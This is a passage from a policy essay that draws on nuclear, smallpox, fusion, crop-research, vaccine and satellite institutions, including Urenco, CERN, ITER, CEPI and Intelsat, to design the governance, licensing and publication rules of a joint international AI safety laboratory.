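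Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the talks. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and no sequence of steps gave both sides equal protection along the way. They also warn against drawing much from a single episode. Governments controlled atomic technology in 1946 and it had few commercial uses, whereas companies already sell AI around the world and software is harder to trace than uranium. These differences would make an international monopoly on AI harder to establish, but it would help that today's great powers know far more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did then.

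### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands later managed to share a dangerous atomic technology, the gas centrifuge, through a much less ambitious agreement to set up a commercial enrichment business under government supervision. The UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) contains the treaty they signed at Almelo in the Netherlands on 4 March 1970. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. Centrifuge plants use much less electricity than the American wartime plants did, which appeals to power companies, and are easier to hide, which appeals to governments that want to build a bomb in secret.

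The company, Urenco, sells enrichment to power companies in competition with other suppliers. The British government, the Dutch government and German utilities own a third each. A Joint Committee of officials from the three countries supervises the company without managing it. Urenco sets prices with its customers and finds new ones by itself, but the governments must agree unanimously on matters that affect the spread of nuclear weapons, including security and classification rules, safeguards against diversion, and transfers of centrifuge technology to other countries. Urenco's managers also consult the committee about changes of ownership. The treaty forbids Urenco to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. Its preamble, in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1970), commits the three countries to a common policy on secrecy and to international safeguards.

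This is a form of residual oversight, or public supervision of an activity run by a company. It has lasted for more than fifty years, and there is no public evidence that Urenco's own plants have ever made material for a bomb. The governments also kept control when the technology moved to a joint venture. When Urenco wanted to develop centrifuges with the French company Areva, the three governments and France first signed another treaty, in Cardiff in 2005. According to a later agreement published by the UK government, the joint venture, which Urenco and Areva owned equally, held a licence to the technology.

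The short list of decisions that need consent is a good model for an AI laboratory, since officials can examine a few transfers carefully but would be poor judges of every sale. However, AI regulators have no measurement for a model comparable to the one Urenco's supervisors have for uranium. Instruments can measure the percentage of uranium-235 in a sample, and experts broadly agree on which percentages are dangerous.

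#### How Khan got the designs

The worst failure happened at a contractor, FDO, a Dutch engineering laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO in May 1972 and within a week was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he had no clearance to go there but went many times with his employers' consent. Nonpro Archive's *Part 1* (2021) points out that the treaty required all three governments to agree before a citizen of another country saw the designs.

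The sources disagree about how early there were signs of danger. According to Nonpro Archive, there was no reason before 1975 to believe that Khan was collecting information for Pakistan. The Carnegie Endowment writes that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he started, because he was asking technical questions unrelated to his own projects. Frits Veerman, a photographer who worked with Khan at FDO, had no safe way to reach the governments. He reported his suspicions to the company, which later dismissed him.

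Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and built up its enrichment programme. Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economics minister and later prime minister, explained Khan's escape differently. In Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, he recalls that American intelligence preferred to let Khan go and follow him. If so, better screening would have helped earlier, but by 1975 the problem was that officials had chosen to wait.

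The damage was probably greater than the Dutch government admitted. VPRO Argos (2005), a Dutch radio programme, quoted an official report which concluded that Khan had been able to gather all of FDO's knowledge of centrifuges. People had previously assumed that he took outdated designs. The programme accused the government of keeping this from parliament since 1979. Khan later confessed to selling nuclear secrets to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported that inspectors had found equipment in Libya and an enrichment programme in Iran, both based on Urenco's designs.

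The Netherlands' partners learned of the breach late. The Joint Committee discussed it in June 1979, according to Hansard (1979), the record of British parliamentary debates. Six months later, an MP asked why the Dutch authorities had kept quiet for four years (Hansard, 1979). By January 1980 the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had received the Dutch report in confidence, but she declined to discuss its findings (Hansard, 1980).

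The unanimity rule gave each government a veto over who saw the technology, but the veto worked only if a contractor in one country followed the rule. A joint AI laboratory would need the same rules for contractors as for its own staff, and member governments should have to tell each other about a suspected leak within days. Even then, a leak of AI technology could do harm sooner than the leak to Pakistan did. Pakistan still had to obtain special materials and build thousands of precise machines, whereas a thief with a model's weights would need only enough computers to run it.

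### Smallpox research under the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) supervises research on variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. The following year Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died after catching the virus at a university in Birmingham, England, where scientists were studying it. WHO then persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. Since the 1980s it has authorised only two collections, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other in Russia, which moved its collection from Moscow to Vector, a research centre in Siberia, in 1994.

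Scientists who want to use live smallpox virus must submit their project to WHO, and an international committee of experts advises whether the work is necessary. Inspectors visit the two laboratories that hold the virus, usually every two years, and WHO publishes their findings. Other laboratories may hold up to a fifth of the virus's genome, and nobody may synthesise the whole of it. WHO has no police or courts, so it depends on national governments to enforce these limits. It could not have forced either the United States or Russia to give up its collection.

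The committee exists because WHO delayed destroying the virus. WHO's experts planned to destroy it by the end of 1993, after scientists had recorded its genetic sequence. WHO postponed this to 1995 and then to 1999. In 1999 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO's member states vote, allowed research to continue until 2002 at the latest and asked for a group of experts to oversee it. In 2002 it extended the permission without setting a new deadline. In 2011 it reaffirmed that countries should eventually destroy the virus and planned to discuss in 2014 when they should do so, but the members could not agree on a date.

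#### Drift or justified revision

Supporters of destruction, who included Donald Henderson, the leader of WHO's eradication campaign, have a good case that this was drift. Scientists completed the sequencing in the early 1990s, and new reasons to keep the virus then replaced the original one. Research expanded to drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests. In 2004 the advisory committee supported adding a marker gene to the virus to make drugs easier to test. Experts on variola often work on it themselves, so a committee that relies on them will usually find that they have another useful experiment to propose. Meanwhile an accident remained possible. In 2014 workers in Maryland found forgotten vials of the virus in a government storeroom, and some of it was still alive.

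Those who want to keep the virus reply that the facts changed. Soviet defectors revealed in the 1990s that their country had produced smallpox as a weapon, which made it more likely that somebody held a secret stock. The anthrax attacks of 2001 made a biological attack seem more likely. Tests with live variola also helped develop tecovirimat, an antiviral drug that American regulators approved in 2018. That year Canadian scientists published their reconstruction of horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered from a company. If a laboratory can build a poxvirus from its genetic sequence, destroying the two collections no longer guarantees that smallpox is gone.

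The extensions up to 1999 look justified because the members made them openly, gave reasons and set another deadline. The 2002 decision is harder to defend because it reversed the default. The laboratories had needed the members to renew their permission, but now they could continue unless the members agreed to stop them, and two powerful members wanted to continue. By 2013 most of the advisory committee thought that diagnostic tests and vaccines no longer required live virus, though most still saw a need for it in drug development. A better rule would have ended permission for each line of research once the experts thought it no longer needed live virus.

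Smallpox research is unusually easy to control in this way. The experts review a small number of projects at two sites, and there is almost no commercial demand for the virus. A joint AI laboratory might run thousands of experiments a year, and companies would want some of the most dangerous results. The smallpox programme still shows that research on something dangerous can produce a commercial product without releasing the dangerous material, since a company sells tecovirimat and the virus remains in Atlanta and Siberia. An AI laboratory could likewise release a monitoring tool for commercial use after testing it on a dangerous model, provided that the tool did not reveal how to build the model.

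### The US Atomic Energy Commission

The consultants of 1946 wanted one international organisation to develop atomic energy and to police it. The United States tried this arrangement domestically with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946 to take over the government's atomic programme, including its weapons. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards.

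The conflict appeared quickly. In 1956 a company wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The AEC's own safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could operate safely there. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway and tried to keep their report confidential. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without a serious release of radiation. The AEC also updated a study of the damage a major reactor accident could do. The new estimates, from 1965, were worse, and the AEC did not publish them until 1973.

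The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not always favour the nuclear industry. In 1961 it separated its regulatory staff from the staff who promoted reactors, although both still answered to the same commissioners. In 1964 its regulators objected to a planned reactor at Bodega Bay in California, close to the San Andreas Fault, and the company dropped the project. But separating the staff did not settle doubts about the AEC. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, several scientists who did safety research for the AEC testified that they lacked confidence in the emergency cooling systems of reactors it had been promoting.

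Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over development and weapons. The regulators no longer had a duty to promote the industry, but many of them had come from the AEC and kept many of their old habits. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived.

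Separating safety regulation from promotion can also delay useful technology, because people blame a regulator for an accident but seldom for a useful reactor that nobody built. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have long argued that this makes it too slow, and in 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. A joint AI laboratory would face the same complaint if its safety reviewers could only say no, since delaying a good monitoring method would leave existing models more dangerous than they need to be. Requiring reviewers to meet deadlines and publish their reasons for refusals would reduce this problem without giving them a share in the income.

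The AEC was a national agency, so Congress could split it with an ordinary law. Members of an international laboratory might have to amend a treaty, so they should separate the roles at the start. The consultants who argued for combining the roles in 1946 were right that inspectors need to do research, and Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own research office. The damage to the AEC came from its responsibility for the industry's growth. The people who judge a laboratory's releases should therefore have their own researchers and computers, and report directly to the member governments rather than through the managers responsible for licences and income.

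## Case histories of shared science laboratories and who may use their results

Unlike the people who set up controls on uranium and smallpox, the founders of CERN, ITER, CGIAR and CEPI worried less about something dangerous getting out than about useful results staying inside the institution or reaching only those who could pay. CERN runs particle accelerators, and ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor. CGIAR is a network of centres that breed better crops, mainly for poor farmers. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, has no laboratory of its own and pays companies and universities to develop vaccines that commercial investors would neglect. A joint AI laboratory would have the same problem, because a method for controlling models does no good until developers use it.

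### What keeps them to their purpose

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the organisation to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work, which in practice means particle physics. CERN may not do work for military requirements, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Dropping either rule would require the written consent of every member state.

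The term "fundamental research" is broad enough to let the work drift, so a more detailed rule about programmes also matters. The Council must approve each new programme, and define what it consists of, by a two-thirds majority of all member states. Any later change to that definition needs the same majority. A director therefore cannot gradually turn one approved project into another, a risk that none of the AI laboratory designs clearly addresses.

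Each CERN member has one vote, however much it pays. Contributions depend on national income, and in 2022 the three largest funders, Germany, the United Kingdom and France, paid about 48% of the total but had three of the 23 votes. A new programme needed a two-thirds majority, or 16 votes, so the three needed five more countries to block one. They could still threaten to leave, since a member can withdraw at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice. The United States would probably reject equal votes in an AI laboratory, given the majority that MacAskill's draft treaty offers it.

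CERN's member governments also oversee its budget through a Finance Committee, on which each has a representative. The director needs the committee's permission to move funds from one budget heading to another, and may accept gifts only if their conditions are consistent with CERN's purposes. The rule on gifts stops a company from using a donation to set CERN's research agenda, but the Convention has no similar rule for joint projects or licence income.

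CERN has stayed with particle physics for seventy years, but it is hard to know how much of that is due to its rules. Its largest collider, a 27-kilometre ring, can do very little except collide particles, and a Higgs boson cannot be sold. An AI laboratory could quickly switch its chips from safety research to training a commercial model. CERN is therefore good evidence that many governments can run a laboratory together for decades, but much weaker evidence that its rules would hold if breaking them were very profitable.

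ITER's members are China, the United States, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, so they include the main rivals in AI. The agreement that created ITER allows it to spend its resources only on showing that fusion power is feasible for peaceful uses. The members must agree unanimously on the director-general, the total budget and new members. If they cannot reach consensus on lesser matters, they vote, with weights that reflect their contributions.

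Any ITER member except the host, Euratom, may leave after ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction cost. That obligation would have helped the hypothetical AI laboratory that turned to licence fees after two governments left. The ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia has remained a member after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. At CERN, two-thirds of the members can expel a country that fails to meet its obligations.

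The ITER agreement also expires. It took effect in October 2007 for 35 years, and the last five are normally for shutting the reactor down, so experiments would have to end in 2037. But the project is so late that it now plans to start its full fusion experiments, with deuterium and tritium, in 2039. The members can extend the agreement by up to ten years in total, but only if they all agree by 2036 and the extension does not change the nature of ITER's work. These rules hold ITER to its mission unusually firmly, because the members cannot keep it open by giving it a new purpose. They also let any one member end the project by refusing to extend it, and a government with a rival AI programme might do that to a joint AI laboratory with the same rules.

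Every two years the ITER Council appoints an independent assessor, who may question any member of staff and read any record. The 2013 assessor was severely critical and recommended changing the director-general sooner. A new one took over in 2015. The assessor judges whether ITER is well managed, so a well-run project could pass even if it was pursuing the wrong goal. An AI laboratory could easily have its assessor also compare each programme with the purpose governments approved.

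CGIAR and CEPI rely more on the conditions they attach to money and licences, and these conditions mostly concern what companies may do.

### What a company must do to use the results

#### CERN, from the Web to Mistral

CERN's most famous release is the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee proposed there in 1989 to help physicists share information. On 30 April 1993 CERN put the basic software in the public domain, so any person or company could use, copy, change or sell it without permission. A competing system, Gopher, lost ground after the University of Minnesota announced earlier that year that it would charge some users for the server software. CERN released a later version of its own software under an open licence, which allowed wide use but set some legal conditions, and it could not have recalled either version.

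The Convention does not mention patents or licence fees, and a result can be generally available without being free. CERN publishes much of its software under open-source licences and some of its electronics designs under the CERN Open Hardware Licence, which it first issued in 2011. A company can make and sell hardware from these designs without paying, though some versions of the licence require it to share its changes. For other inventions, a company has to negotiate a licence. For example, a group of institutes led by CERN developed the Medipix chips, which count individual X-ray photons, and makers of medical scanners have licensed them.

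A current CERN project will test how these habits work with an AI company. On 15 October 2026 CERN announced a statement of intent with Mistral, a French developer of large AI models, to build a "Large Physics Model". The partners would train it on billions of simulated proton collisions. It would reconstruct collisions, flag unexpected signals and do other work that now takes a chain of specialised algorithms. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said the partnership would develop AI that could serve all physicists "and be shared".

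The announcement gives no terms for ownership or licensing. CERN must publish "the results of its experimental and theoretical work", and the partners could reasonably disagree about whether that includes the weights of a model that a company helped to train. They might also disagree about whether Mistral may use the training methods in its commercial models. These are questions about property and fairness, because a model of particle collisions is unlikely to hurt anyone. A safety laboratory that trained a model with a company would face the same questions and would also have to consider whether the model could be dangerous. It would have much less bargaining power once training had begun.

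#### ITER and knowledge that members bring with them

ITER has the most detailed rules of the four, partly because its members supply most of the reactor as finished parts instead of cash. Their contractors arrive with inventions of their own and make more along the way. The annex to the ITER agreement calls the first kind background intellectual property and the second generated intellectual property. Contractors declare both in a shared database, as Takano (2016), in *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property*, explains. (Intelsat, the satellite organisation, also had rules for sharing inventions made under its contracts.)

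Suppose a Japanese company makes a magnet part for ITER. The part needs an alloy the company has already patented, and during the work the company invents a new way to weld that alloy. It owns both the alloy patent and the welding method, but what it must share depends on who is asking and why.

| Who wants to use it | The new welding method | The existing alloy |
|---|---|---|
| An American public laboratory, for fusion research | Free and permanent licence | Free and permanent licence |
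| An American company, for a commercial fusion reactor | Licence on terms at least as good as other customers get | The owner must make its best efforts to offer similar terms |
| An American company, for a hospital scanner | The annex encourages the owner to agree | The annex encourages the owner to agree |
| A British company, for a commercial fusion reactor | Only under rules that all ITER's members have approved | The owner decides |

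The American users would get their licences through the US government. If the alloy were a trade secret instead of a patent, the Japanese company would not have to give the public laboratory a free licence. It would only have to try to sell the laboratory a licence or the finished item. ITER owns what its staff invent and licenses it to members on similar terms. It keeps the royalties, so in principle it has a reason to prefer inventions that sell, but governments pay for nearly everything and the royalties have been too small to matter.

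These rules are fair on paper, but for years companies found them slow. More than thirty fusion companies attended a workshop ITER held in 2024, and many had struggled to get information. David Kingham of the British company Tokamak Energy said that knowing individual ITER scientists had helped but was no substitute for an official channel. When governments signed the agreement in 2006, hardly any private fusion companies existed to ask for documents. By 2024 ITER had more than a million documents, and many contained background property that staff had to check before releasing them.

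Access has improved since then. ITER's Private Sector Fusion Engagement Project, which began in November 2024, lets companies based in member countries request technical documents if they sign a user agreement. Staff first screen the documents for export-controlled material and other people's intellectual property. By April 2026 they had shared more than 10,000 documents, around 1% of the collection. In late 2025 ITER also made two of its main simulation programs open source, after every owner of background intellectual property in them had agreed. Britain has been outside ITER since it left Euratom, and Science|Business reported that wholly UK-based companies would not receive all of ITER's knowledge.

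An AI laboratory would have more trouble with background property than ITER has had. Much of its research would use companies' models, and a monitoring method might reveal how one of those models works or depend on a tool that the model's developer owns. The developer could then delay the method's release indefinitely. ITER tries to identify background property when it signs a contract. An AI laboratory should also refuse to build a safety method on anything it has no right to pass on.

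#### CGIAR's test for exclusive licences

CGIAR (2012) treats its research results as international public goods, but its principles allow a centre to give one company exclusive rights to sell a result. The exclusivity must be necessary to improve the result or to increase its benefit to the people CGIAR serves, and it must be as limited as possible in time, territory or type of use. Public bodies must still be able to use the result for non-commercial research that serves CGIAR's aims, and anyone must be able to get it during a food emergency. A centre can drop one of these exemptions only if it persuades CGIAR's central office that it has compelling reasons.

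The argument for allowing any exclusivity is that companies need an incentive to bring a new seed to market. A company has to multiply the seed, test it locally and persuade farmers to try it. If that works, a competitor can sell the same seed without having paid for any of this. *Reconciling private rights and public goods* describes the policy and gives this kind of incentive as its only purpose.

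Each year the board of a CGIAR centre must certify that the centre has followed the principles, and the centre must give the central office and a group of outside experts a justification for every exclusive licence. CGIAR then publishes a summary. Centres may charge reasonable fees if the fees don't divert them from their mission, and they may not sign confidentiality terms that would prevent the central office from auditing a licence.

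*Reconciling private rights and public goods* also counts the licences. Centres reported 22 from 2012 to 2016, 23 in 2017 and 71 in 2018. According to CGIAR (2025), they reported 311 from 2017 to 2024, an average of 39 a year. An exception has become routine, which looks like the normalisation of deviance that Barnett and Finnemore describe, although 284 of the 311 licences came from one centre, CIMMYT, which breeds maize and wheat. Its licences for maize hybrids last five years, cover particular territories, forbid the licensee to claim intellectual property and preserve both exemptions. In 2024 alone it licensed 35 hybrids to 37 organisations, so no company had close to a monopoly on its work.

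The outside experts accepted the reasons for all 41 licences reported in 2024, but nobody had measured whether exclusivity was necessary. CGIAR's own figures give some reason to doubt that it was. A Senegalese company, BAAMTARE, makes Aflasafe, a product that protects crops from a poisonous mould. In 2024 it sold 200 tonnes in Senegal and Gambia, where it had limited exclusivity, and about 308 tonnes in Mali and Burkina Faso, where it did not. The markets differ, so this proves little about exclusivity, but the experts have asked CGIAR to make such comparisons systematically.

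An AI laboratory could use CGIAR's test with one change: it should not grant exclusive rights to the method underlying a tool, because every competitor's model would then remain more dangerous than necessary. It might still reasonably grant a company three years of exclusivity if the company needed that to adapt a monitoring tool for hospitals.

#### CEPI's right to find another manufacturer

CEPI writes its conditions into its funding agreements with vaccine developers (*Equitable Access Framework*, 2023). A company may have to keep a rolling safety stock, a reserve of doses that it replaces before they expire. It may also have to give CEPI a share of its revenue from rich countries. CEPI's *Equitable Access Review* (2025) found that both terms fitted CEPI's access policy. The revenue share can pay for more vaccines, but it also gives CEPI a small financial interest in high prices.

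CEPI's most powerful right is a "public health license", which lets it take the work to another manufacturer if a partner cannot or will not deliver. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, found what appeared to be one in CEPI's agreement with CureVac, a German company developing a COVID-19 vaccine. CureVac gave up on that vaccine in 2021 after poor trial results, so nobody learned how well the right would have worked. It might have worked badly, because making a vaccine takes practical knowledge that a licence doesn't transfer.

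The same right would be more useful for software. A company could buy a safety method and then shelve it, perhaps because it made the company's products slower. If the laboratory had kept a working copy and the right to license the method to others, a competitor could have it running within weeks.

### The dispute over CEPI's terms

CEPI began in 2017 with a fairly demanding access policy and soon replaced it with a two-page one. *Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)*, a critique published by a campaign on the COVID-19 response, argues that the shorter policy no longer specified what CEPI's negotiators had to put in a contract. Under the first policy, CEPI would set limits on a vaccine's price, whereas under the second it would work out prices with others in global health.

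CEPI's staff had already defended the change in a journal article, *Finding equipoise* (Huneycutt, Lurie and colleagues, 2020), which presented it as a balance between access and the need to attract developers. Their argument is strong for the diseases CEPI was founded to deal with. Companies don't expect large profits from a Lassa fever vaccine, for example, and those with good technology can always put their scientists on more profitable work. Strict terms could therefore drive away the best developers and leave no vaccine to share.

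This defence justifies flexible terms better than vague ones. CEPI could have kept a short list of conditions that every contract must meet and negotiated the rest. The defence also does little to justify secrecy. Public Citizen could not establish exactly what CEPI's COVID-19 contracts required, and campaigners later asked CEPI's chief executive to publish the terms, in a letter that Public Citizen reproduces. Companies have an interest in hiding prices from competitors, but CIMMYT publicly discloses its licences and still finds dozens of partners a year.

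CEPI has since strengthened its oversight, with mixed success. A review published by CEPI (2022) recommended that it keep its role in price negotiations and consider adding people from civil society and poorer countries to its Equitable Access Committee. CEPI's later review found that by 2025, turnover on the committee had made it hard for members to meet regularly. Under CEPI's *Equitable Access Committee Terms of Reference* (2026), the committee leads revisions of the access policy, its chair reports to every board meeting, and CEPI publishes summaries of the committee's discussions.

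A mild form of the critics' demands has also reached international law. DNDi (2026), a non-profit developer of medicines for neglected diseases, quotes the WHO pandemic agreement's article on public funding of research. The article covers terms that promote timely and equitable access, and the publication of those terms. The terms "may include" affordable pricing and licences for manufacturers in developing countries, but they don't have to.

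CEPI could weaken its policy so quickly because its board had the power to change it. The founders of CERN and ITER wrote their rules on results into treaties, which a board cannot change.

| Body | Where its main rules on results are | Who must agree to change them |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Founding convention | Every member state |
| ITER | Founding agreement and annex | Every member, by ratification |
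| CGIAR | Principles adopted in 2012 | The central office and a council that includes its funders |
| CEPI | Board policy and individual contracts | The board, and the company if it has already signed |

An AI laboratory will also meet companies that have better offers and ask for easier terms. Its negotiators should be free to compromise on price, and on exclusivity within CGIAR's limits. The treaty should fix the safety conditions so that no negotiator has the authority to concede them.

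### Publishing results that could do harm

None of the four bodies has to show that a result is safe before publishing it. Their founders expected most results to be harmless to know, even when products based on them could hurt people. A flawed vaccine can injure thousands of people, but only after someone has manufactured and administered it, and medicines regulators can step in before that happens. CGIAR relies on regulators in the same way. CIMMYT has used a company's technology to develop genetically modified maize that resists drought and insects, and a partner organisation licenses it to seed companies only in countries that have approved it. Nigeria approved four varieties in 2024, and six companies then received licences. Scientists could publish long before any of this, because publishing a paper about the maize does not release it to farmers.

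CERN once had to answer a serious safety question about an experiment. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists reviewed the question for CERN in 2003 and 2008 and concluded that the collisions posed no danger. Their best argument was that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. An AI laboratory could not make a similar argument, because its experiments have no natural precedent.

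ITER comes closest to having a rule for dual-use results. Its members may use what they receive or generate under the agreement only for peaceful purposes, and may not pass it to anyone for making nuclear weapons. They also need not transfer anything that their own export laws forbid. CERN's Convention has a similar exception for information that a member considers too sensitive to share. Both exceptions let each government decide what to withhold. The Convention has no exception for a dangerous discovery by CERN itself, and read literally, it would oblige CERN to make the discovery generally available. Adding an exception would require the consent of every member, and a physicist would probably publish the discovery before they all agreed.

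Some AI results are dangerous to publish. If a laboratory publishes a training method that makes models both easier to supervise and much more capable, a company can apply it the same week, without building a factory or, in most countries, getting a regulator's approval. The laboratory therefore has to check results for danger before publishing them, because nobody else will have seen them.

Some of the rules that work well for seeds and fusion would do harm in AI safety research. CGIAR's research exemption would give public laboratories around the world access to a dangerous method. ITER's promise of equal treatment would give it to every member, including any with a secret weapons programme, and irrevocable licences would prevent the laboratory from withdrawing it. CEPI's reserve powers exist to get a product to more people, whereas an AI laboratory would sometimes need to stop a licensee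 from using one.

Abandoning the duty to publish would be a mistake, though. Most safety research is not dangerous, and a laboratory that could keep any result secret by calling it dual-use would have an excuse for hiding failures or favouring a member's companies. ITER holds results back for "a reasonable period of time" to seek patents, and ITER's *Intellectual property* describes a Publication Board that oversees its publication procedure. An AI laboratory could similarly delay publication, perhaps for 60 days, while reviewers outside the licensing office decided whether a result was dual-use. If it wasn't, or if they missed the deadline without asking for more time, the laboratory would have to publish.

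The laboratory would withhold a dual-use result until there was evidence that releasing it to particular users under particular conditions would be safe. CGIAR's test could then limit the secrecy. The laboratory would have to show that each restriction was necessary and as narrow as possible, justify it every year to outside experts with clearance to see the result, and publish at least the number of results withheld. The treaty should contain both the duty to publish and the exception. The list of dangerous kinds of result should be easier to change than the treaty, because reviewers would need to add new kinds within days, without waiting for every parliament to ratify the change.

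## Case histories of international bodies turned into companies

Unlike CERN and ITER, the satellite organisations Intelsat and Inmarsat sold a service, and their member governments eventually turned both into private companies. Intelsat, founded in 1964, ran the first global network of communications satellites. Inmarsat connected ships at sea and carried their distress calls. After each privatisation, a small intergovernmental body remained to make sure the company kept certain promises to the public.

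### How the United States and its allies shared Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States had the technology to build a satellite network alone, and AT&T, its dominant telephone company, was planning one. The American government wanted a network that would also reach poor countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company directed to set up a global system with other nations. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement to own the system jointly.

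Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the opening American share as 60.1% and its guaranteed minimum as 50.5%. The annex to the agreement lists the opening share as 61%, which fits the other rules better. Newcomers could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, so a founder's share could shrink to 83% of its original size. This would reduce an American share of 61% to 50.6%, but would reduce one of 60.1% to 49.9%, just below half.

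The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the main budget headings, the charges to users and COMSAT's own fee, needed more support. For these, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required the members in favour to have at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member. The United States started with 61 votes, so these decisions needed 73.5. The other founders had 39 votes between them and could pass nothing without the United States. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 of the 12.5 extra votes the United States needed, so it also needed at least one European country.

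If the members still disagreed after 60 days, an extra 8.5 votes were enough for some of these decisions, mainly on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. The European countries could then delay but not block a decision that the United States and the other three allies supported. According to Forethought, the members made most decisions unanimously. This may mean that they cooperated well, or that the Europeans went along when they knew they would lose.

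Intelsat's founders required the largest member's votes plus some extra votes for a decision, so the United States always needed a partner. MacAskill's draft treaty does not copy this rule, and its two-thirds threshold would sometimes let the United States decide alone. A joint AI laboratory could easily use Intelsat's rule for major decisions. It should not copy the 60-day exception for releases, because supporters of a risky release could wait until they needed fewer votes.

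COMSAT was the contractor that managed the satellites, but it also cast the American votes, which gave it a majority on the committee that supervised it. The agreement limited this conflict of interest by requiring COMSAT to invite competing bids for equipment and to get the committee's approval for any contract over $500,000. When bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time, COMSAT was supposed to spread the work among members roughly in proportion to their shares. An AI project that hired a frontier developer would need similar limits, and should also bar the developer's staff from representing a government.

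Contractors had to disclose the inventions they made while working for Intelsat. Each member, and any company in its territory, could use these inventions without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's system. The rule did not cover rockets, which could carry nuclear warheads as well as satellites. A joint laboratory could let companies use a dual-use method for monitoring models but forbid them to use it for training more capable ones. This restriction would be harder to enforce than Intelsat's, because a company can use a training method in private, while a rival satellite network is easy to see, so inspectors would need access to the company's training records.

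### Why the members privatised it

The interim agreement obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements. Negotiations began in 1969, and the permanent arrangements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) also created an assembly in which each country had one vote. The assembly dealt with general policy, while a board with votes based on investment ran the business.

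The United States had expected to lose its majority and had accepted this in return for a quick agreement and control over the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. The episode shows that a dominant founder can give up control on schedule. However, American negotiators expected their technological lead to shrink, so they had good reason to make a deal while it was large. A government that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to promise to reduce its votes later.

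Intelsat's founders wanted a single global system. The permanent agreement kept that aim but included a procedure for separate systems, on which the assembly could only make recommendations. Intelsat began to compete with domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional networks in the 1980s. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with it in 1984, and the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened in 1988.

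Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of use. When competitors forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The lower prices helped poor countries, but Forethought gives them as one reason rich members stopped supporting Intelsat. The end of the Cold War had also made the United States less interested in using satellites to win over developing countries. In 2000 Congress passed a law to press for privatisation, and on 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and customer contracts to a private company.

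A joint laboratory that paid for safety research by selling popular tools could lose its income in the same way. Competitors could charge less for similar tools because they would not have to fund the research. The member governments would then have to contribute more, cut the research or sell the laboratory, and by then they might care less about the reasons they founded it.

### Intelsat as a model for AI

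In a Forethought report, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that early Intelsat proves governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value. Governments signed the interim agreement only two years after Congress created COMSAT, and the satellites covered every continent by 1969. MacAskill and Hadshar attribute this speed to American urgency, the small number of founders and the decision to leave difficult questions for the permanent agreement. The allies gained access to technology they could not yet build themselves, while the United States gained prestige and cooperation on radio frequencies and ground stations.

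Intelsat also changed which satellite technology was used. AT&T's engineers were working on satellites in medium orbits, which were closer to being ready but needed expensive ground stations to follow them across the sky. The American government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, because poor countries and military units could use them with simpler equipment. Forethought suggests that an international AI project could similarly fund safer kinds of AI and prohibit unsafe applications, which is the most useful part of the comparison for a safety laboratory. But geostationary satellites also proved very profitable, so Intelsat never had to keep using a design that was better for the public but earned less.

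MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge four important differences between satellites and AGI:

- The benefits of AGI could be far larger. They estimate the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at more than $600 billion. This may make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a great deal.
- AGI would matter more to armed forces, so the United States might refuse to share it widely. They suggest limiting membership, perhaps to the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence.
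- Governments developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled the rockets, whereas private companies lead in AI and own most of the chips.
- The United States depends more on its allies for AI, particularly on Taiwan for making chips and on the Netherlands for chip-making machines. This gives the allies more influence, but they may use it to hold out for better terms.

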